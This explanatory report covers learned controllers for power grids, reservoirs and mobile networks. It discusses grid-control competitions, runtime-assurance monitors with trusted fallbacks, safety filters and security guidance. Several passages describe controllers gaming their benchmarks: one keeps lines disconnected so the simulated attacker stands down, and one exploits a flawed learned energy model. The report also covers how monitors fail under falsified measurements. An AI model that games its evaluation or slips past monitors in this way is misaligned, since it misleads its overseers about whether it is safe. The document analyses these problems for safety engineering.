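Operators usually relieve an overloaded line through redispatch, which means moving generation from one plant to another. Redispatch costs money, whereas rearranging the network costs almost nothing. Electricity spreads over all available paths, so disconnecting a line or splitting a substation into two separate parts shifts power onto other lines.

Grid layouts are hard to optimise because there are so many of them. Each line, generator or customer connection at a substation can attach to either of two metal bars. A substation with 12 connections has 2¹¹ = 2,048 distinct arrangements, and two such substations have about 4.2 million combinations. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that conventional optimisation scales poorly here, so many methods consider only a few substations or simplify the physics.

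RTE, the French transmission operator, launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to test whether reinforcement learning could help operate the grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the 2020 editions. An agent had to keep a simulated grid running for a week, acting every five minutes. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and could also adjust generators. A line that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected automatically, which could overload others. If any customer lost power, the run ended.

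The edition had two tracks. In one, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the agent faced unfamiliar mixes of renewable energy. Each track had 24 hidden test weeks, scored on this scale:

- −100 for an immediate blackout
- 0 for lasting as long as an agent that does nothing
- 80 for completing the week
- 100 for completing it and also cutting operating costs by a further 20%

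A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51. There were nine weeks in the first track and seven in the second that no agent completed, and no agent earned the points for lower costs. The agents saw the complete state of the network at every step, which made their task easier than that of real operators, who have to work with missing and faulty measurements.

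### Learned proposals, simulated before use

Baidu's entry cut the list of actions to 1,000. A neural network with a few million parameters then ranked them for the current situation. The program simulated the highest-ranked actions and chose the one that left the lines least at risk. All ten leading teams in each track tested actions in the simulator before choosing one. The teams also used written rules, such as doing nothing unless a line is close to its limit and reconnecting lost lines as soon as possible.

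Other editions followed a similar pattern, as van der Sar and colleagues record.

| Edition | Learned part of the winning entry | Conventional part |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (two winners) | One network acted alone; the other proposed actions | The second winner simulated the proposals |
| Spring 2020 | A network chose substation layouts | A rule reconnected lines |
| Late 2020 | Baidu's network ranked actions | Simulation and written rules |
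| 2021 | A network that seems to be Baidu's | Rules, with simulated emergency actions |
| 2022 | A network guided a search through future moves | An optimiser adjusted generators |
| 2023 | A trained agent chose layouts | An optimiser adjusted generators |

Only one of these winners, from 2019, relied on its network without running any simulations. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) also finds that successful entries typically combine expert rules, RL agents and simulation.

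In Google's chiller system, a hand-written program proposed actions and neural networks predicted their effects. The typical entry in the grid competition reverses this, with a neural network proposing actions and a physics simulator predicting their effects. A bad network mostly misses opportunities, because the simulator screens out its dangerous proposals. But this protection depends on the simulator's accuracy, and in the competition the agents tested their actions on the same platform that then ran the grid.

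Learning improved the results modestly. The 2020 entry from Huawei, another Chinese technology company, started with expert-guided choices that scored 40 to 45. A network trained to imitate those choices scored about 40, and RL then raised its score to nearly 50. Entries that chose their grid actions without learning came second in one of the 2020 tracks and again in 2021 and 2022. The 2022 team also tried RL but did no better with it than with search.

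### A 2026 controller without learning

Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, entered the 2026 edition, held under the name of the European research project AI4REALNET. The simulated grid had 186 lines and 62 generators. Their controller has no learned decision rule. It draws up candidate actions from a library of substation layouts, from an optimiser, and from a linear formula that estimates where power will go when a line opens:

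new flow on line 1 = old flow on line 1 + *L* × (old flow on line 2)

If line 2 carries 100 MW and *L* is 0.4, opening line 2 adds 40 MW to line 1. The controller then simulates each candidate over the next ten minutes with the full physics and compares overloads, wasted renewable energy and the cost of moving generation.

The controller completed 189 of the 208 final test weeks and ranked among the top five entries. It made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took about 10 seconds, within the five minutes available. The team also ran variants of the controller on 764 practice weeks.

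| Controller | Weeks completed out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without the policy of keeping certain lines disconnected | 679 |
| Without an existing optimiser that adjusts generators | 631 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 |
| The existing optimiser alone | 70 |

The last row shows that a conventional controller can perform badly even when engineers can read its objective and limits. On its own, the optimiser did worse than doing nothing, mostly because it called for changes in generation that the plants could not carry out. The same optimiser was one of the most useful parts of the full controller, which first checks its proposals in a simulation.

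Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried using learned models in three roles. A neural network that proposed extra actions did not detectably improve the score. Another, which ranked actions, only matched the hand-written formula. A policy that acted without comparing simulated results performed worse after training than before. The researchers limit these findings to the models they tested, and they ran the controller on one power network with one type of attack.

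One of the controller's rules exploits a weakness in the benchmark. The simulated opponent cancels an attack if any of the lines it could target in that region is already disconnected. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each of the three regions when the grid isn't too heavily loaded. The opponent carried out 62 attacks in the 764 weeks with this rule, compared with 2,378 without it. On a real grid, disconnecting these lines would not stop storms from damaging others, and the operator would lose three spare paths.

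The trick is visible because the team wrote it down as a rule. Training that rewards survival could also teach a learned policy to leave lines disconnected, since agents that only reconnected lines suffered 3,513 attacks and agents that did nothing suffered 1,226. The policy's high score would then look like robustness. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) had already warned that researchers often adapt their methods to a particular competition.

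Other recent results also suggest that learned agents are some way from being usable on real grids. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents that each control part of a network and observe only some of it, and found that existing learning methods performed poorly. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) studies an agent that plans ahead in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero, but tests it on a grid of 14 substations, the same small benchmark used in 2019.

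### Assistants in control rooms

The competition's organisers intended the agents to assist operators, not to be fully autonomous. In the 2021 edition, agents could raise an alarm when they predicted they would fail, and earned points for warning early enough and naming the right part of the grid. A limit on the number of alarms discouraged constant requests for help.

European operators have begun to use such assistants. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission operator's control room. The tool recommends actions to relieve problems on the grid, and people keep full control. The paper also describes the use of AI in these control rooms as still in its infancy. La Javaness, which won in 2023, is turning its entry into an assistant for dispatchers. The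 vendor's blog post, *The Evolution of Grid Operations*, says the aim is to keep the expertise of retiring operators available, not to replace operators.

Language models are used differently, to help engineers analyse the grid. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents software that lets a language model run a conventional grid simulator on request. An engineer might ask which lines would overload if a transformer failed, and the model would translate the question into commands and summarise the results. The software is a testbed, and its designers list human oversight, traceable steps and role-based access rights among the requirements for industrial use. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes AI agents for control-room analysis. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds several similar projects that leave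 the calculations to conventional solvers.

This arrangement protects against arithmetic errors, but the model can still give the solver the wrong case, for example by removing the wrong transformer from the simulation. The log therefore needs to contain the exact commands as well as the summary, so that an engineer can catch such a mistake before acting on the answer.

### Simulating many operators with AI

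*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), uses a mathematical game to study what happens when many companies on one grid adopt AI. Tests of a single controller can't show this. In the game, some players generate power and others buy it for groups of customers. Overall performance is the sum of the players' benefits, minus the cost of generation and a large penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand. The best value the researchers found was close to zero, and worse results were negative.

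In each round, the program picks one player at random to change its output or consumption. The player chooses action *a* with probability

P(*a*) = exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)) ÷ (sum of exp(*T* × *u*) over all the actions it considers)

where *u* is the player's own benefit and *T* determines how strongly it favours better actions. Players usually make good choices, but sometimes make bad ones. In the main experiment, players with AI considered every possible action, and players without it considered only actions close to their present one. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 players of each type and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 rounds.

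With one or three AI players of each type, the measure ended on average at about −15,000 or −16,000, close to the best value. With more players, the system improved faster at first, but a growing number of runs later fell towards about −4.5 million. In the baseline test, no run that reached that level recovered.

The runs collapsed because players with AI could make larger mistakes. A player without AI might produce 10 MW too much, which the next players could easily offset. A player with AI could change output by hundreds of megawatts, which they might be unable to offset. When the researchers restricted AI players to small changes too, the runs no longer collapsed, but they settled at about −970,000, well below the best results. Three other advantages did not cause a collapse: acting more often, losing communications less often, and choosing the best action more reliably.

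These results are weak evidence about real grids. The players with AI use no learned model and differ from the others only in the rules the researchers gave them. In the main experiment, those rules gave them more options but made them no better at choosing among them, which is an unfavorable assumption about AI. The game has no lines that overload and no cascading failures. RAND released the paper without formal peer review. Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model they started from, and that model had not shown the same two outcomes. RAND's popular summary makes the study sound more realistic than it was by describing "thousands of simulations of a working power grid".

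The simulations suggest that limiting how far any controller can move in one step could give others time to correct a mistake, whether it came from a bad forecast or a learned policy. Google's server-floor optimiser had such a limit. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or keeping AI to less critical positions.

### What operators and regulators accept

Computer security rules already restrict where a learned model can run. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the US national energy laboratory NLR, summarises NERC's rules for protecting critical infrastructure as currently allowing no cloud service. The laboratory therefore plans language models that run on an operator's own computers, or even a laptop. If the slides summarise the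 rules correctly, an operator could not control equipment covered by them with a system like Google's for chillers, in which a program in the cloud sent the commands.

For *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators said that a more volatile power system needs more active balancing, and they regarded automation as essential. But they also worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Past experience with too many tools and outdated systems contributed to their hesitation. A sample of 15 volunteers can't represent the whole profession, but their answers suggest that operators may resist a new assistant because of their experience with earlier tools.

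An opinion column in the trade publication RTO Insider raises the more basic objection that AI could bring random behaviour into systems engineers designed to be predictable. This objection applies most directly to language models, because a trained network with fixed coefficients gives the same output for the same input.

Companies that sell to the industry are more optimistic, though some also put conventional control first. In an interview by Larson (2026), *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation*, Mark Robens of Siemens Energy says that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected data. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from the software supplier OATI, presents three deployments as moving from pilot to production. A sponsored article in Utility Dive promises that grid management will change from a reactive, manual process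 into a proactive, intelligent system. None of these sales arguments is an independent test.

According to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up the studies that new power plants need before they can connect. The US National Academies scheduled a public workshop on AI in the electricity system for 26 October 2026. Saman Zonouz, a member of its planning committee, told Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) that he wants a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system fails or comes under attack, rather than an AI system that can never fail. His laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can trick such systems.

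## A learned policy with a monitor and a trusted fallback

With runtime assurance, engineers can let a learned policy operate equipment without first proving it safe. SOL's agents and Google's chiller plants also had fallbacks. In the full version of this design, engineers verify the fallback controller and calculate how early the monitor must switch to it. The safety guarantee then holds whatever the policy does, as long as their assumptions about the equipment are right.

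### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which goes back to a 1998 conference paper by Lui Sha and three colleagues. Sha explained it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller runs the equipment most of the time because it performs better, and a monitor switches between it and a simple, reliable controller. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's department, describes Simplex more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

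*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list but not add, delete or change any item. They then check that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct even if the fast program is faulty.

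A command to a valve is harder to check, because the correct command is often unknown. Under Sha's rule, the monitor therefore accepts any command that would leave the simple controller able to keep the equipment stable, and rejects all others. An accepted command may still be wasteful or strange.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its second controller uses the control laws of the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the second one can handle. Neither controller learns from data, but the same reasoning applies to a neural network, because the monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works.

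Engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switch. If the policy and the fallback share a computer, for example, a policy that uses up all the memory could stop both. Engineers also have to verify that the simple controller runs on time and works correctly under every fault the designers have allowed for.

### Safe states and recoverable states

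Equipment can be within its limits and already beyond saving. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet. Designers therefore need to distinguish three sets of states:

- The safe set, *S*, contains every state within the limits.
- The recoverable set, *R*, contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system within the limits from then on.
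- The trigger set, *T*, contains the states in which the monitor leaves the policy in control.

*T* must lie inside *R*, and *R* inside *S*. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) says that designers commonly confuse *R* with *S*. A monitor that waits until the system reaches the edge of *S* may switch to the fallback too late for it to help.

For a car at distance *d* from a wall, with brakes that slow it at a rate *a*, the highest recoverable speed is

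*v* = √(2*ad*)

At 25 metres, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, this is 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. A car travelling at 80 km/h at that point is in *S* but not in *R*. Better brakes would enlarge *R*, so *R* depends on the equipment as well as on the fallback. The fallback may also need more control over the equipment than the policy has, or it might be unable to undo the policy's actions.

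Few large systems have such a simple formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe two alternatives. In the first, engineers compute a recoverable set in advance, but this becomes impractical with many variables, and the methods often find a set much smaller than the true one. In the second, the monitor simulates the fallback from the present state, many times a minute if necessary, and checks that it ends in a condition known to be safe. This suits more complex equipment, but it needs an accurate model, and errors tend to grow as the simulation gets longer.

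### Calculating the switching level

Suppose a learned policy controls the inlet of a small reservoir that fills much faster than the town reservoir in the opening example. The water level must not rise above 5.0 metres. The water rises by at most 0.2 metres a minute when the inlet is open. The fallback closes the inlet, which takes two minutes. The monitor reads the level once a minute from a sensor that may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres.

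The monitor has to switch at

5.0 − 0.2 × (2 + 1) − 0.1 = 4.3 metres

Each delay or uncertainty takes away part of the reservoir that the policy could otherwise have used.

| Reason for the margin | Room lost | Highest level still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The inlet takes two minutes to close | 0.4 m | 4.6 m |
| The monitor reads the level once a minute | 0.2 m | 4.4 m |
| The sensor may read 0.1 m too low | 0.1 m | 4.3 m |

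In the worst case, the sensor first reads just below 4.3 metres when the true level is just below 4.4, so the monitor leaves the policy in control. A minute later the water is just below 4.6 metres. Even with its largest error, the sensor now reads at least 4.3, so the monitor switches to the fallback. The inlet finishes closing two minutes after that, with the water just below 5.0 metres. This calculation slightly overestimates the final level because it assumes full flow until the inlet is completely shut.

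The edge of the recoverable set is at 4.6 metres. If an engineer set the switching level there without allowing for the sampling interval and sensor error, the water could reach 5.3 metres.

Upgrading the equipment can recover some of the room. Reading the level every ten seconds would raise the switching level to about 4.47 metres, and an inlet that closed in one minute would raise it to 4.5 metres. A better sensor would raise it by at most 0.1 metres.

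The assumed rate of rise matters most, because the monitor multiplies it by three minutes. If heavy rain could push the rate to 0.3 metres a minute, the monitor would have to switch at 4.0 metres. If nobody had considered the rain and the setting stayed at 4.3, the water could reach 5.3 metres even with the monitor and the fallback working as designed. The calculation protects the reservoir from any mistake the policy makes only if the assumptions about the reservoir are correct.

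### Handing control back

The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the policy. If it did so at the first reading below 4.3 metres, the policy might immediately open the inlet again, and repeated switching would wear out the valve. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the fallback in control until the level has dropped to, say, 3.8 metres, or until a person has found the cause. The fallback must not cause other harm in the meantime. Keeping the inlet shut will eventually empty the reservoir, so the fallback also needs a rule for low water.

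False alarms cause problems of their own, as the US Air Force found with a system that prevents F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The pilot is the unverified controller in this case. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

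Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. They had measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and they counted an automatic recovery as justified if it started with less than 1.5 seconds left. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them with no protection. Control room operators could likewise turn off a monitor, and lose its protection, if its switching level were so cautious that it kept interrupting a policy they trusted.

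### Switching compared with the smallest safe correction

A monitor doesn't have to replace a command completely. A safety filter finds the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. If *p* is the policy's command, the filter chooses the command *u* that minimises

(*u* − *p*)²

among those that keep the system in a recoverable state. The chiller program at Google's partner sites, by contrast, removed unsafe candidates before it chose an action.

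Suppose a pump that responds instantly fills the reservoir in place of the slow inlet. At full speed it still raises the water by 0.2 metres a minute, and the sampling interval and sensor error stay the same. At a reading of 4.8 metres, the true level could be as high as 4.9, so the water can safely rise by only another 0.1 metres before the next reading. The pump can therefore run at up to 50% of full speed. The table compares three kinds of protection at that reading.

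| Policy's command | Switch based on the level alone | Switch based on the command's effect | Smallest safe correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The first switch stops the pump at any reading above 4.7 metres, because full speed might then cause an overflow. The second follows Sha's rule and rejects only dangerous commands. The filter interferes least, and its output changes gradually, which avoids the abrupt switching that wears out equipment.

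Many filters also slow the approach to a limit. They require that

(margin after the next step) ≥ (1 − α) × (margin now)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With a margin of 0.4 metres and α at 0.5, at least 0.2 metres must remain after the next step. The policy can get closer to the limit, but only in smaller and smaller steps.

This flexibility makes a filter harder to verify than a switch. The filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, usually with a model of how the equipment responds to each possible command. Engineers must show that a permitted command will always exist and that the filter will find it in time. With a switch, they mainly need to show that one fixed fallback works from every state in *R*. Hobbs and colleagues note that simple, predefined recovery actions can be verified in advance and are easier for people to understand and trust.

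### Mobile networks: too fast to explain each decision

In mobile networks, learned controllers can balance traffic between cells or put lightly used equipment into a low-power state. O-RAN, an open design for the radio part of these networks, lets programs from different suppliers do this through two controllers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decision systems for network control, reports that the slower controller's loops take more than about a second and the faster controller's loops take about 10 milliseconds to 1 second. That time has to cover collecting and sending measurements, making a decision, and carrying it out.

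A control loop that runs every 10 milliseconds makes 100 decisions a second. Nobody could read an explanation of each command before it took effect, and generating one would use up time the controller needs. Engineers can analyse a decision afterwards, but by then a bad command has already taken effect. Al-Eryani calls runtime assurance close to the only practical approach for such loops, because engineers can verify the fallback and the switching condition in advance and don't have to verify the learned policy.

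A fast controller can leave the monitor too little time for a full check. The design in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026) sends high-risk actions to several independent validators, but its faster controller can't wait for their answers. For that controller, the design checks each action only against locally stored limits. It sends actions outside those limits to the slower controller for full evaluation, and looks for suspicious patterns only after actions have taken effect. The paper acknowledges that this gives less protection than the full check.

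A fallback also loses value if its command arrives late. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026) simulated one cell in which conditions changed just as a new model took over. With no safeguard, the total shortfall in performance was 47.0 units. Returning to the earlier arrangement when performance crossed a threshold cut this to 20.5. Bringing in the new model gradually, and backing off when the loop became unstable, cut it to 7.6, an 84% improvement. When the corrective command arrived 40 steps late, the improvement was only 5.6%. The simulation had two variables, so the percentages won't carry over to a real network. The paper points out that the specification for managing learned models in mobile networks sets no limit on this delay, and without one an engineer can't calculate the level at which to switch.

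Several learned controllers may act on the same cells. Belter and Głąbowski's (2026) review, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, finds no general method for assuring such controllers in combination. One controller might put a cell to sleep to save energy while another is steering traffic towards it. Each command could pass its own monitor, because each monitor treats the rest of the network as roughly fixed. The review proposes recording the assumptions behind every accepted decision and rechecking the decision when one of them changes. These checks also take time, and the fastest loops have little to spare.

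### What the monitor must be able to observe

The reservoir calculation was based on a sensor error of at most 0.1 metres. A mobile network operator can't always assume such a limit, because many of its measurements come from customers' handsets, which it doesn't control. In October 2026 Al-Eryani published a proof of what a monitor must be able to observe for its guarantee to hold when some measurements may be completely false.

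The monitor must be able to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on even when any of its measurements, up to the number the designers have allowed for, are false. Suppose a reservoir has two level sensors, reading 4.0 and 4.8 metres, and the safety boundary lies between those levels. If either sensor may be broken, the monitor can't determine whether to switch to the fallback. A third sensor resolves this if only one of the three can be wrong.

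When the readings don't determine the true level, a monitor can still act on the worst level that fits them. Al-Eryani shows that such a monitor never misses a real danger, as long as the number of false measurements and the ordinary noise stay within their assumed bounds. However, it also switches to the fallback when nothing is wrong, and in a bad case the fallback runs the network permanently. A cautious operator who fails to meet the condition therefore loses the use of the learned policy before losing safety.

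The condition is easier to meet because the monitor needs information only about the quantity that matters for safety. In the study's simulated network of six cells, the monitor could tolerate one false measurement when the limit applied to the load of every cell, and three when it applied to the total load. The operator can also add measurements that handsets can't falsify, such as counters inside the base stations. With two of these counters, the monitor could tolerate one false handset-based measurement, and with three it could tolerate false values in all six, because the counters alone were enough to determine the state of the network. Two neighbouring counters did better than two on opposite sides, though the reverse could be true in a different network.

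The monitor may need several readings to work out which measurements are reliable, and the switching level must also allow for that delay. If the reservoir's monitor could establish only what the level was two minutes earlier, the water might have risen another 0.4 metres since then, so the switching level would drop from 4.3 to 3.9 metres.

An accurate monitor can't keep the system within its limits if the fallback is too weak. In one test, Al-Eryani added real traffic to a single cell. The system stayed within its limits with up to two extra sessions per period but exceeded them with five. The monitor measured the true load and correctly switched to the fallback, but the fallback couldn't move enough traffic away from the cell.

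The paper has one author, uses a simplified linear model and takes most of its figures from the six-cell simulation. Its exact condition applies to measurements without random noise, and a separate result covers bounded noise. Its method for reconstructing the network's state is too slow for the fast loop it is meant to protect. An operator can use the proof to see what to check before deployment, but nobody has yet shown a monitor of this kind running in a live network.

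### Removing the guard to see what the policy has learned

A system with a good filter can have a perfect safety record even if its policy is terrible. *Who Earns the Safety?* (Wang, 2027; released June 2026) tried to separate the filter's contribution to safety from the policy's. It tested heating controllers in two simulated buildings, with 60 one-day runs for each method. Safety mostly meant keeping rooms within a comfortable temperature range.

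Each policy's commands passed through two protective layers before reaching the heating equipment. The first was a filter that made the smallest correction needed to satisfy a margin rule like the one above. The second, the runtime guard, kept commands close to those in past records and blocked combinations of settings that made no physical sense. Wang logged what the policy proposed, what each layer changed and what the equipment received.

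For one neural network that imitated recorded actions, the guard made 85% of the total correction, so it would be mostly wrong to credit the filter or the policy with the good behaviour. Wang then trained some policies with a penalty for relying on the filter. Without such a penalty, a policy trained with a filter in place has little reason to stop making unsafe proposals, because it never experiences their results.

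The study also tested the policies without the guard but with the filter still in place. The best policy in that test used a small simulated quantum circuit and had been trained with the penalty. Its proposals were much safer than those of the same circuit trained without the penalty, so training with the penalty had improved the policy itself.

An ordinary neural network trained with the same penalty did far worse. It was trained using a learned model of energy use, and the policy found combinations of settings for which that model wrongly predicted low consumption. This controller used an average of 586 kWh per run with the guard on and 2.6 million kWh with it off. Over one day, the higher figure is an average of more than 100 megawatts, far more than any building's heating system would use, so it is mainly evidence that the policy had pushed the simulation into physically unrealistic conditions.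 The optimiser in the fan example went wrong in the same way.

Wang concludes that a learned energy model is safe only with a suitable guard. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the quantum policy, trained with the same kind of energy model, stayed stable without the guard.

With both layers on, the predicted temperature violations were larger after correction than before for all six learned policies. For the best quantum policy, they rose from 0.043 to 0.305. The guard had no temperature target of its own, so it may have moved actions toward familiar equipment settings even when that made comfort worse. Correction reduced violations only for the hand-written rules, which had proposed much worse actions. A protective layer can prevent one kind of harm while adding to another, and an overall safety score wouldn't show this.

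Two simulated buildings are limited evidence about real plants, and no operator could safely repeat the test on a live grid. An operator can still record every command the policy proposes alongside the command carried out. If the monitor intervenes twice a year, the policy is probably staying within the limits by itself, but if it intervenes every hour, the plant is relying heavily on the fallback or the filter to stay within them.

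### What an auditor can verify

An auditor can check the reservoir's protection almost completely. They can recompute the switching level from five numbers in a minute, then look up the inlet's closing time and the sensor's last calibration. They can also feed the monitor a false reading of 4.4 metres on a quiet day and time how long the inlet takes to close. Such tests also show whether the fallback still works after months without use.

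These checks remain valid when engineers replace the policy, because the calculation doesn't depend on it. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main advantages of runtime assurance, but they warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. The new policy may stay within the limits and still waste electricity or wear out the pumps.

The log still doesn't show why the policy acted as it did. Suppose the policy kept the inlet fully open at 4.2 metres and the monitor switched to the fallback a minute later. An engineer can establish from the log that the monitor acted correctly and that the water peaked at 4.7 metres. The policy may have been preparing for a rise in demand, or it may have learned something false about the inlet. As in the opening example, the log contains no forecast that would show which explanation is right, so the engineer has to experiment with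 the policy to find out.

The log also needs to record which controller was in charge, because operators may use the log to train the next policy. Without that information, the water would always seem to stop rising soon after 4.3 metres, even when the policy commands an open inlet. A policy trained on those records could learn that an open inlet is harmless.

A fault in a shared monitor can affect many sites at once, just as a fault in a shared model can. If a faulty update makes every water-level sensor appear to read half a metre too high, many inlets may close at the same time. None of the reservoirs would overflow, but the towns could run short of water. Testing one monitor at one site would not reveal this problem, so an auditor also has to examine what happens when many fallbacks take over together.

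## What security agencies and EU law ask of AI in control systems

In December 2025, security agencies published advice that discourages operators from letting AI control equipment directly but does not forbid it. The EU's AI Act is binding, and its main duties for infrastructure begin in December 2027. The Act classifies a system by its role in safety, regardless of whether it predicts or acts.

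### The December 2025 guidance

Nine agencies from seven countries endorse the voluntary guidance in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate led the work.

The agencies distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. They advise operators to put passive systems' recommendations through the plant's usual process for approving changes, and to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". They cite safety and delay, because an AI system may be too slow for a control loop and a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

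The agencies use the word "limit" rather than "prohibit". They expect that some AI will change control logic, and suggest requiring a person to step in when triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state. For example, a waterworks might let a policy set the chlorine dose up to 2 milligrams per litre and require an operator's approval above that. Waiting for approval makes an already slow system slower, so the advice suits setpoints and schedules, which can wait a few minutes. An operator who followed it strictly would have to keep AI out of loops as fast as those in mobile networks.

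The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back into the OT network. An intruder who took over a forecasting model could then falsify its forecasts but couldn't use it to reach the pumps. This preference favours models that predict or advise over policies that act directly. A forecast can come back as a single number that a person or a simple program checks, whereas a policy that runs outside the plant and sends commands every few minutes, as Google's did for its chillers, needs a standing connection into the network. Running the policy inside the plant avoids that connection, and the agencies note that some local controllers already run small pre-trained models.

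CISA and its partners also say operators should set thresholds for returning the plant to conventional automation or manual control, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. They don't explain how to calculate these thresholds. With a predictor, an operator can use forecast error, such as an average error above 5% for a day. A policy makes no forecast, so its threshold has to be based on what happened to the plant, and some of the harm may have occurred by then.

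The agencies ask operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components and to identify the AI in the log separately from ordinary machines and users. Otherwise, if an agent worked with an engineer's permissions, as Amazon's coding agent reportedly did, its commands would look like the engineer's own.

The agencies are firmest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. These models can invent plausible but false information and pass it to an operator. The agencies place them mainly in business networks, working on data exported from the plant, with smaller predictive models closer to the equipment. They make no equally firm statement about small trained policies like the one at Yokkaichi, though they doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical decisions alone.

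In one recommendation, the agencies write that software safety thresholds can move from setpoints towards anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns, as operators gain experience. This may catch faults that a fixed limit would miss, but it could make a plant harder to audit, because an auditor can't read a trained model's criteria the way they can read "stop at 5.0 metres". An operator can keep the fixed limit and add the anomaly detector alongside it.

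The guidance reflects the judgement of people who investigate attacks on industrial systems, and it contains no measurements of how well its recommendations work. Both of its worked examples concern predictive maintenance, in which a model estimates when a machine will need repair. One is an invented business case for a generator, with a target of 25% less downtime. In the other, the model has read-only access to the plant's data. Neither example shows how to supervise a model that issues commands.

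### Which systems EU law treats as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI meant as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them.

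The amendment also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, among other purposes. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, so an operator can't avoid the duties just by calling a controller an energy-saving tool.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) classify an infrastructure AI system as high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The draft lists six such functions, from detecting dangerous situations to supervising another safety system. It also limits the category to systems used by operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same product could therefore be high-risk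 at one waterworks and not at another.

Several examples in *Critical Infrastructure*, from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, show that the law does not classify AI systems by whether they predict or act.

| System | Does it command equipment? | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor for drinking water | No | Yes |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No | Yes |
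| AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Energy demand forecast, with core safety functions handled separately | No | No |
| Warning of a likely power outage, on which an operator may act | No | No |

None of the help desk's examples for water, gas, heating or electricity is a learned policy that sets pumps, valves or generators, so operators must infer how the rules apply to one. Under the draft guidelines, assessors should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Suppose a learned policy runs a reservoir's inlet to save energy, and an independent float switch shuts the inlet before the water overflows. The operator could argue that the policy isn't a safety component. If the operator replaced the float switch with a learned detector, the detector would almost certainly be a safety component, even though it only estimates the water level and raises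 an alarm.

The law therefore gives operators a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function. It gives them less reason to choose a learned predictor with a conventional controller over a learned policy that acts directly, because a predictor that supplies input to a safety function can also be high-risk.

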